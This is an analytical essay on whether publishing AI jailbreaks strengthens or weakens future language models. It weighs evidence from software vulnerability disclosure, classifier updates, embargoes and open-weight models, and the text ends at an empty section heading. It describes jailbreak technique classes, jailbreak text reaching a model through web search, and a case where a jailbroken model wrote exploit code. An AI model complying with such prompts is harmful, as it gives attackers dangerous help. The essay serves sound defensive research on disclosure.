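# Does publishing jailbreak techniques harden or weaken the next generation of AI models?

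## What is published when a jailbreak is published, and where it goes

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that makes it produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Most jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The blocked output ranges from hate speech to instructions for chemical weapons. Some jailbreaks unlock only one specific behavior, while universal jailbreaks work for a wide range of harmful requests.

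People publish jailbreaks in research papers, code repositories and social media posts, and for a time there was also a website devoted to them. Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, since publication helps both the makers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Jailbreaks complicate this choice because they are text, and companies train language models on text, much of it from the web. A jailbreak published today may therefore end up in the training data of a future model. New jailbreaks will probably keep appearing, since *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

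### Why jailbreaks exist

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why post-training leaves gaps.

They called the first one competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, do what the user asks, and avoid harm. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for a prompt that makes them conflict, such as a fictional role that the model can only play well by dropping its refusals. Sometimes the model then follows the wrong objective.

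The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining. A model learns rare languages, odd formats and simple ciphers from the web, while the examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer and mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. This gap can widen as models become more capable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry and academic consortium, cites other researchers' evidence of a threshold in ability, below which a model cannot decode a disguised request and so responds harmlessly, and above which it decodes the request and complies unless its safety training covered that disguise.

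If a jailbreak works because safety training missed a form of input, publishing it shows the model's maker which gap to fill. But if it works because the model's goals conflict, the published example may only help the maker fix that one prompt, without resolving the conflict.

### Measuring an attack

A jailbreak's effectiveness is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the jailbreak is used. Suppose a model answers 3 of 50 harmful requests when a tester sends them plainly, and 20 of the 50 when the tester rewrites them using one jailbreak. The attack success rate is 20/50, or 40%. The model answered 6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak added 34 percentage points.

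Maple and colleagues measured both rates on eight models and found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% of responses. They also give reasons to distrust a success rate reported on its own. Some studies count any reply other than a refusal as a success, while others count only replies that fulfill the harmful purpose. The grader is usually another AI model. When they checked theirs against human labels, it had marked 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful.

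Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack reuses a fixed, published prompt, while in an adaptive attack the attacker adjusts the prompt to the model being tested. A model can do well against every static attack in the literature and still be jailbroken by an adaptive one, so a falling success rate for old prompts is weak evidence that a model has become harder to jailbreak.

### The layers of protection

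Post-training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Companies also add safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. They also monitor for misuse, using slower and more powerful systems, and sometimes people, to review past conversations. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists two more places to intervene: the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation, and the process by which the model picks each next word.

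These layers change at different speeds. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreak detectors perform over time, reports that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A company can update a separate classifier much more often. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), simple classifier adjustments often take 1 to 10 days, while new defense techniques or architecture changes take weeks to months. Monitoring doesn't block a request when it is made, but it can reveal a jailbreak that the other layers missed.

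Fast repairs cause false positives, where a safeguard blocks harmless requests. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against a reported way around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. Within about two weeks the classifier was blocking that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged ordinary coding and debugging work more often. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had earlier triggered the same model's biology safeguards. The question went through days later.

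None of this helps much with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its maker can release a better version but cannot update the copies already in use, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers. A jailbreak that works on those copies keeps working for as long as people run them.

### Five things a person can publish

"Publishing a jailbreak" covers at least five different acts.

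1. The fact that a flaw exists. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case says that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards and what the model then did, which was to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. It does not reproduce the prompts.
2. The kind of technique. Maple and colleagues report that role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, against 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small alterations of wording. They keep back which specific attacks they ran.
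3. A working prompt, which a reader can copy and use at once.
4. Attack code, which produces new prompts automatically and can often adapt them to a chosen model. Such code is common: Xu and colleagues list 34 published attack methods, and 28 of them have open-source code.
5. A jailbreak corpus, meaning a public collection of jailbreak prompts, sometimes with the answers models gave. Piet and colleagues released one with 3,900 jailbreaks alongside 19,650 harmless requests.

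Each item on the list generally leaves an attacker less work than the one before it. The amount of text a later model could learn from does not follow quite the same order. A repository of attack code may contain hardly any finished prompts, while a corpus with answers holds thousands of examples of a model complying. The five also differ in how they help defenders. A customer or government that knows a flaw exists can ask questions, but an engineer training a classifier needs examples.

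Finders also choose when to publish, and the terms for that choice come from software. Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC, a US coordination center that has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988, distinguishes this from what people call "responsible" disclosure. The finder sets the timetable under responsible disclosure, whereas the finder and maker negotiate it under coordinated disclosure, sometimes through a third party.

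For jailbreaks, the middle option is often missing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have reported jailbreaks themselves, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required a confidentiality agreement with no end date. They say many finders post on X instead. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks is closer to the software model, in that finders sign nothing and may publish once they and Anthropic have agreed on timing.

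### Five routes from publication

Attackers are the most obvious audience for published jailbreaks. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, users uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked, and the most popular appeared at the top of the page. A published jailbreak mainly saves its readers work. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four managed all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Publishing their methods would have saved others most of that work, though perhaps not all of it, since even after seven answers the eighth took at least three more hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and say that Russian cybercriminals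 have used jailbreaks too. Those cases establish that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not that the techniques came from researchers' publications.

Publication also reaches the people who maintain the classifiers. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and its response to a jailbreak depends partly on whether the technique is widely known. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A private report can lead to the same repair without alerting attackers, provided that the maker acts on it. Detectors also need repeated updates because they lose accuracy as new jailbreaks appear.

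A third destination is the post-training data of later models. A developer can pair published jailbreaks with refusals and train the next model on the pairs. This may make the model more resistant, or it may only teach the model to pass the test, which is one reason Maple and colleagues give for keeping their attack prompts secret. Test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it makes the model's test results misleading. More subtly, a model may learn to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and this kind of refusal is one possible explanation. Another is that the models or the automated grader could not make sense of the disguised text.

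Published jailbreaks also enter pretraining data when developers scrape web pages in bulk, without anyone selecting them. A jailbreak may appear in a research paper that explains why it works, a forum thread that celebrates it, or a corpus that shows a model obeying it, and a model could learn quite different things from each. Developers can filter out such pages if they know what to look for. Whether the remaining text makes a model more resistant or more compliant needs to be tested experimentally, since either effect is plausible.

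The last route needs no training, so a prompt on a public page can affect a model whose training ended long before the page went up. Many models now search the web while they work, and whatever they retrieve becomes part of their input. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) documents a harmless case in which AI research agents looked up the published questions and answers of the tests they were taking. For one early medical benchmark, they could find nearly a quarter of the answers. Jailbreak text has reportedly reached a running model through its search tool too, and a security researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* noted that it could also enter training data.

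### Models in use and models to come

Publishing a jailbreak can affect current and future models in opposite ways. The effect on models now in use depends on whether attackers or classifier engineers act first, and on what the models retrieve when they search. The effect on the next models depends largely on what enters their training data and what they learn from it. A prompt might expose today's model for a week but help to harden its successor, or it might be blocked within a day but stay in scraped data for years. Because nobody can take back a published text, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to release something as irreversible.

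The second question is also much harder to study, because the next model differs from the current one for reasons unrelated to publication. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to see how far chance alone changes which attacks work. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random starting point of their post-training, the most effective of 91 attack templates on one was also the most effective on the other 67% of the time. When the models were also pretrained separately, with the same data and the same safety training, the figure dropped to 27%. Separately pretrained models were still broadly similar in which prompts they failed to refuse, with the failure rates of two such models correlating at 0.811 across all the prompts.

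These models had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the numbers may not carry over, but the difficulty they show probably does. When last year's most notorious jailbreak fails on this year's model, the developer may have trained on the published prompt, or the new pretraining run may have produced different weak spots. Telling which happened requires comparing the new model with one trained the same way but without the published text, and developers of commercial models have little reason to build one.

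## What disclosure did to patching and attacks in software

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that software makers delay fixing flaws until the flaws are public, and that users cannot protect themselves against flaws they don't know about. Opponents say that publishing a flaw teaches attackers a method while most users are still exposed. Both sides can be right about the same flaw, so the question is which effect is larger. Shevlane and Dafoe have warned against applying the answer from software to AI, but researchers have at least measured both effects in software.

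### A break-even rule

Suppose a maker needs 100 days to repair a flaw that nobody has published, and the few attackers who already know about it launch one attack a day until then. Users would face 100 attacks. If publication triples the rate to three attacks a day but pushes the maker to finish in 30 days, users would face 90 attacks, slightly fewer than without publication. If publication instead raises the rate to five a day, users would face 150 attacks in the same 30 days.

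More generally, suppose there are *a* attacks a day for *T* days without publication. If publication multiplies the attack rate by *k* and divides the repair time by *s*, the total changes from *aT* to *aT* × *k*/*s*. Publication reduces the total as long as *k* is smaller than *s*. In the example, *s* is 100/30, or about 3.3, so publication increases the total once attacks exceed 3.3 a day.

The rule is crude because it treats all attacks as equally harmful and assumes they stop on the day of the repair. A patch protects only the users who install it, so the repair time should run until users are protected, which may be long after the maker releases the patch. The rule also assumes somebody is already attacking. If only the finder knows about a flaw, the starting attack rate is zero, and publication can only add attacks unless an attacker would have found the flaw later anyway.

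### Whether publication speeds up repair

The main evidence on *s* comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC with records from SecurityFocus, which ran a public database of flaws. They then estimated how disclosure changes the "hazard" of a patch, which is the chance that a maker releases a patch on a given day if it has not released one yet. If 1,000 flaws are unpatched one morning and makers patch 20 of them that day, that day's hazard is 2%.

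A hazard model multiplies a baseline patching rate, which can change as a flaw gets older, by a factor for each characteristic of the flaw, such as its severity or whether the public knows about it. The model handles two cases that would distort a simple average. Some flaws still have no patch when the study ends, and the model can include the days they have waited without assuming when a patch will arrive. Other flaws become public partway through, and the model can treat them as secret before that day and public after it.

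Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. If the daily chance is constant, the average wait for a patch is one divided by that chance, so raising it from 2% to 5% would shorten the wait from 50 days to 20. On these assumptions *s* is about 2.5, and disclosure is a net benefit if it multiplies the attack rate by less than that.

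Nobody assigned flaws to disclosure at random, though, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records do not capture. Many of the undisclosed flaws were also due to become public. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, notes that CERT/CC gave makers 45 days to resolve a problem, with extensions for difficult cases, so makers already had a reason to hurry. The effect of publishing a flaw, compared with keeping it secret forever, may therefore be larger than the estimate. Ozment also cites earlier work by Arora and others in which immediate disclosure made makers more likely to release a patch at all.

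Derek Jones reanalyzed the 2010 study's data, which covers 2001 to 2003, in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code. He began with a survival curve, which plots the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. The public flaws stayed unpatched longer than the private ones, which seems to contradict the idea that publicity speeds up patching.

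Jones suggests that the curve arises because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers patch those flaws first. In an invented example, makers patch a dangerous flaw in 20 days if it is private and 15 if it is public, and a minor flaw in 100 days if it is private and 60 if it is public. Publicity speeds up both kinds of repair. But if 80% of the private flaws are dangerous and only 20% of the public ones are, the average wait is 36 days for private flaws and 51 for public ones. A model that controls for severity avoids this problem by comparing flaws of similar severity.

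Jones then fitted such a model and concluded that patches take 35% longer on average when a flaw is private. But his average coefficient for private disclosure is positive, which in this type of model means that patches arrive sooner. If he coded the variable as he describes, private flaws had a daily chance of a patch 35% higher than public ones. The average also hides a large change over time. For a flaw of typical severity, his coefficients imply that the daily chance of a patch for a private flaw was 2.8 times that for a public one in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Jones himself calls the model's quality very poor. His post is a useful warning about raw curves, but weak evidence for or against the 2010 estimate.

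### Attacks on decoy computers

Attackers do not report what they do, so researchers need to observe them to estimate *k*. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The data covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for signs of attempts to exploit them. They compared flaws that were secret at the time, flaws that were public but had no patch, and flaws that had a patch.

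Researchers could recognize attacks on the secret flaws only because someone later published those flaws. The data therefore omit flaws that never became public, which matter most to someone who has found a flaw and is considering keeping it secret.

The paper's first method compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. By this method, publishing a secret flaw appeared to add 0.74 attacks per decoy per day, and patching a published flaw appeared to remove 0.48. Both figures seem to depend on a sign error. The average number of attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publishing shrinks to about 0.25 extra attacks a day, and the effect of patching a published flaw almost disappears.

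Other methods gave different results. When Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself over time, publishing added 0.11 attacks a day and a patch added another 0.17. When they also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, patching a published flaw appeared to remove about 31 attacks a day. This estimate is hard to believe, since published flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45 attacks a day.

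Publishing is associated with more attacks under all three methods, so *k* is probably above 1, but the estimates of *k* differ. The sample is small, since only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and the decoys recorded attempts rather than damage.

The study is more informative about why patches can help attackers. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days after a flaw and its patch were released together. Attackers had a reason to hurry because many users were slow to install patches. Even coordinated disclosure therefore starts a race between attackers studying the patch and users installing it.

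### Attacks on real companies

Honeypots may attract more crude attacks and fewer sophisticated ones than real companies do. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Ransbotham and Mitra used a much larger record from real networks, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems scan network traffic for patterns that match known attacks. Ransbotham and Mitra compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported to a limited group, such as the maker.

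Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, so their total number was about the same. In the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer from the earlier end that defenders responded faster, since attackers abandon a method that no longer works. If so, *k* and *s* roughly cancelled out. Their earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer total attacks under immediate disclosure.

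The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come early, when fewer systems have been protected, and under full disclosure the attacks also reached more firms. The attackers may also have stopped for another reason, such as a newer flaw to exploit. Ransbotham and Mitra found that full disclosure had a greater effect in periods when finders reported many flaws, which may mean that attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. This gives finders a reason to avoid publishing during a busy week.

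*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used the same alerts to study "vulnerability markets", in which two companies, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid finders for flaws and limited who could see the details. Critics worried that the details would leak to attackers. The study found that attackers were no less likely to exploit a flaw that had come through a market, but that they took longer to start and caused fewer alerts.

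Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), estimates the size of these effects. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws in the sample. The risk of exploitation within a week of publication was about 73% lower for flaws that came through a market. That estimate is uncertain because attackers exploited only 39 flaws that quickly, and it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The daily number of alerts was about 28% lower, and the evidence for this is stronger. The finding about overall risk is less settled because a later version of the study reported that markets reduced it too.

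The markets and the public channels handled different kinds of flaws. Ransbotham controlled for the recorded differences, such as a flaw's complexity and its likely damage, but unrecorded ones may remain. He suspects that limiting access to the details did more good than paying the finders. If he is right, the result supports coordinated disclosure whether or not finders are paid.

Ransbotham also found that attackers exploited a flaw more often if defenders already had a signature for it, the pattern a detection system uses to recognize an attack. He takes this as some evidence that attackers learn from signatures. But defenders probably write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which would produce the same correlation.

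A similar problem affects the best-known recent figure, from *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. *Responsible Exposure?* covers 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and that attackers exploited. When working exploit code came out before a patch, attackers had an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to fix these flaws, even after the patch arrived. That contradicts the claim that publishing an exploit speeds up fixes, at least among the companies that have to install the patch.

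Kenna sold software for managing vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial interest in showing that attackers were ahead. It did acknowledge that published code helps antivirus companies write signatures, and so may make attacks easier to detect without making them more common. The sample also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploited, so it cannot show how often exploit code is published and no attacks follow. The figure applies only to working code, which about a third of the flaws had before a patch existed, and not to cases where a finder publishes only a description.

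More than 80% of the exploited flaws in the sample had a patch by the time they appeared on the CVE List, the standard public catalog of software flaws. Yet in about nine of the study's 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. Having a patch ready at publication shortens the wait for a fix, but users still have to install it.

### Whether anyone else would have found the flaw

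All of these comparisons concern flaws that became public sooner or later. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) asked whether finders should report flaws at all, even privately to the maker. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, which many users will not install for months. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the report causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

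Rescorla compared the two choices for a finder who is the first to discover a flaw. Let *P* be the cost of the attacks that follow once the flaw and its patch are public. If the finder reports the flaw, the cost is *P*. If the finder stays silent, there is some probability *p* that an attacker will discover it independently. The attacker can then exploit it secretly, at an extra cost *S*, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway, which adds *P*. If no attacker discovers it, the cost is zero. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost only if

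*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*.

Suppose the public attacks do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 25. Reporting the flaw then reduces expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery is above 100/125, or 80%. Even if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, the threshold is 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage, because fewer attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would soon expose it.

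He then tried to estimate *p*. If a program has a limited number of flaws, new discoveries should become rarer as people find and fix them. If there are so many flaws that discoveries hardly slow down, two people searching at random are unlikely to find the same one. Rescorla found little sign of a slowdown in four operating systems or in flaws grouped by the year they entered the software. Even the more optimistic of two models that fitted his full data set implied that half of the flaws would remain undiscovered after about 2.5 years. He concluded that finding flaws might not be making software noticeably safer.

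Ozment replied that the data was not good enough to support this. The dates in Rescorla's database could be wrong by several months, many flaws were missing, and it did not account for changes in the number of people searching. Ozment compiled better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, and found signs that its supply of flaws was shrinking. In later work with a larger data set, he and Stuart Schechter still found the decline, though it started later and was slower than he had first estimated.

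Ozment also tested the assumption that people search at random. Using patch announcements and vulnerability reports, mainly for Microsoft products, he found that different people often discovered the same flaw independently within a fairly short time. One likely reason is that when someone invents a new way to look for flaws, many others adopt it and find the same ones. His evidence covers people who reported what they found, and attackers may search differently. Still, it undermines the assumption behind Rescorla's low estimate of *p*.

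Others objected to how Rescorla framed the problem. In a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, Whelan (2004) compared flaw-finding to bailing out a leaking ship, where the water level may not fall but would rise if the crew stopped. This reply works only if attackers would have used the flaws that finders removed, which Rescorla doubted. On another mailing list, Ariel Waissbein argued that the main benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. Rescorla's formula leaves this out because it counts only the attacks that use one particular flaw.

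A further objection concerned worms, programs that spread from one computer to another without human help. Rescorla had assumed that a small group would exploit a secret flaw on a small scale. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a worm could spread widely while nobody else knew about the flaw or could block it. Under the formula, if secret attacks do nine times as much damage as public ones, reporting the flaw is worthwhile once the chance of rediscovery exceeds 10%. Rescorla answered, in a message that Tödtmann (2004) quotes, that fast-spreading malware did not change the reasoning much. The inequality keeps the same form, but the threshold moves so far that the decision could easily change.

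### What changes when AI writes the exploits

The data in these studies comes from 2019 or earlier, when people wrote exploits themselves. AI models can now do some of this work, as Claude Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers who got past its safeguards.

A common compromise is to describe a flaw but withhold the code. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues in which intrusions stayed relatively low while only a description was public, and rose dramatically once attackers had tools. But if an attacker can give the description to a model and get a working tool back, withholding the code protects users for less time. A model that can read code can also help an attacker work out what a patch fixed. The delays of 40 and 16 days that Arora and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how long users have today.

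Their model of attackers suggests that the number of attacks would also rise. Each attacker has a fixed cost to write or obtain an exploit, and attacks only if the expected gain is greater. Some attackers are skilled programmers with low costs, while others depend on tools somebody else made. Cheaper exploits would draw in more of the second group, and sooner after publication, which raises *k*. AI can also help makers write patches faster, which raises *s*, but users still have to install them. These changes probably weaken the case for early disclosure where installation is slow, and weaken it less for an online service that its maker can update centrally.

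But AI also weakens Rescorla's argument for silence, which depends on a low chance that anyone else will find the same flaw. If many people use the same few models to search the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and attackers can run those models too. Someone who finds a flaw this way has less reason to expect it to stay secret during a long embargo.

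## Which features of software disclosure carry over to jailbreaks

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against applying conclusions about software disclosure to AI. They argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers only under certain conditions, which software flaws often meet, and that AI researchers had assumed the same benefit without checking whether those conditions held. The paper predates ChatGPT and does not discuss jailbreaks, but its conditions are general enough to apply to them.

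### What decides who benefits

How much a publication helps attackers depends largely on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They must also be able to use what they read, which takes understanding and often money or equipment. Experts can use almost any publication but need it least, while people with no skill may not be able to use it at all. People in between gain most because they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Working code widens the zone because less skilled people can run it.

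Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The last two are problems for mechanical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

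Disclosure works better for software. Shevlane and Dafoe note that makers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that it often installs automatically over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe are somewhat optimistic about installation, since attackers in the Kenna data often exploited flaws faster than companies patched them.

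### GPT-2 and Grover

The debate that prompted the paper began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while embargoes for software flaws often last only about one.

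*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Rowan Zellers defended its release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, arguing that researchers needed a realistic attacker to develop defenses and that a serious adversary could easily build a bigger model, since training the largest version cost only $35,000. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy.

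Shevlane and Dafoe were not convinced, because a government might be able to build its own model but many other propagandists could not. Detection also became harder when Grover's developers ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, unless the detector could train on many of the remaining articles.

At first, only researchers who applied could get the largest version of Grover. Some months later, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues released it to everyone, partly because other groups had published large models. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not count other groups' releases as a reason for their own, and should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, each release gives other groups a reason to publish too.

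Shevlane and Dafoe treated AI differently from software vulnerabilities mainly because its misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

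This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. The harm that follows a jailbreak may be hard to prevent, but the jailbreak itself exploits a digital product. Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest kind to patch. Jailbreaks may therefore resemble software flaws more than GPT-2 did.

### Whether a fix exists

Google has argued that jailbreaks do not suit the system it uses for software flaws. In October 2025 it started a reward program for flaws in its AI products, paying up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks do not qualify, although Google encourages people to report them through its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that these reports record details such as the model version and the user's context,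 which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google has also said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts."

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that last claim. They say some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools, which let a user mark a response as unsafe but not describe the jailbreak that produced it. Google received only a record of one bad answer, which makes it hard to fix a technique that works on many requests.

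The disagreement is partly about different layers of protection. Retraining a model is slow, as Google says, but a developer can update a classifier quickly, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. A classifier that blocks a technique is less complete than a typical software patch because the weakness remains in the model, and an attacker who changes the prompt enough to get past the classifier may still be able to exploit it.

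*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four makers on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The team, mostly from FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave runs, adapted most of its techniques from public sources instead of copying prompts, because it expected makers to have blocked the well-known wordings. Two of the models had no universal jailbreaks among the 1,500 combinations tested, while the other two had many. All four makers could read the same public sources, so publication alone evidently did not lead to repair. But the results for the first two models suggest that a maker can block more than the exact prompts it has seen.

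One of the weaker makers had also improved unevenly. Its newer model had none of the universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that the testers had found in its predecessor, but it had about as many or more in the other four areas. A software patch, by contrast, usually removes a flaw for every purpose.

The test left out attacks that adjust themselves to a model's replies, so the two stronger models may still be vulnerable to those. FAR.AI also tests models for developers, so it has an interest in outside reports being seen as useful. Still, Google seems too pessimistic about published prompts and their close variants. A short embargo makes sense if a maker can block those in days or weeks, but if the only remedy is years of research, waiting for a fix amounts to not publishing.

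### Who installs the fix

Most people use models such as Claude or Gemini through the maker's servers. When the maker updates a classifier there, all of these users get the new version immediately. This removes the installation delay that made software patches less effective, so the repair time in the break-even rule ends when the maker deploys the fix.

Attackers also can't study the patch to a hosted model, because the update stays on the maker's servers. They can still test the model from the outside by sending prompts to see which ones now fail, as the Grover experiment with filtered articles illustrates.

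The developer can also watch for people who use the published prompt. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, notes that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. That may deter some attackers, and it helps the developer judge how much damage a publication has done. However, people who got harmful answers before the prompt was blocked, such as instructions for a weapon, still have them.

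None of these advantages apply to an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Cloud companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters, but attackers don't have to use those companies. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model can at best help its developer improve the next version.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may not help attackers much either. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become far easier. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). An attacker who can download a model with its safeguards already removed has little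 use for a prompt that gets past them. For these models, publication has a smaller benefit than it does in software and usually does less harm. The main danger is that the same prompt might also work on a hosted model.

### Whether one jailbreak affects several makers

A software flaw often affects only one product, but it can affect products from many makers if they share code. Coordination centers such as CERT/CC exist partly for such cases. AI models from different makers can have the same weakness even without shared code, because the makers train similar models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways.

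Chang and colleagues measured how much of a weakness two separately trained models share. They took the 10% of prompts that worked best on each small model and tried them on another model trained on the same data in a separate pretraining run. The prompts worked about 93% as often as on the original model, and about 92% as often when the pretraining data also differed. The single best attack usually changed from one pretraining run to another, but attacks that were strong on one model were generally strong on another.

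These figures probably overstate the overlap between companies, since all the models in that comparison had the same design and safety training, and none had classifiers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models from three developers and found that a jailbreak was more likely to carry over if it was strong and the two models represented text in similar ways. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems. But the differences between the four makers in the FAR.AI test show that a maker's other safeguards can stop techniques that work elsewhere.

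An embargo agreed with one maker is therefore not enough. Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak to company A, waits 30 days for the fix and then publishes. If the jailbreak also works on the models of companies B and C, which were not told, their users face the same risk as under full disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality agreements in some reporting programs do not clearly allow a finder to warn other companies. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly allows this. Publication would reach every maker, including those that ignore private reports, but it would reach attackers at the same time.

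### Whether others would find it anyway

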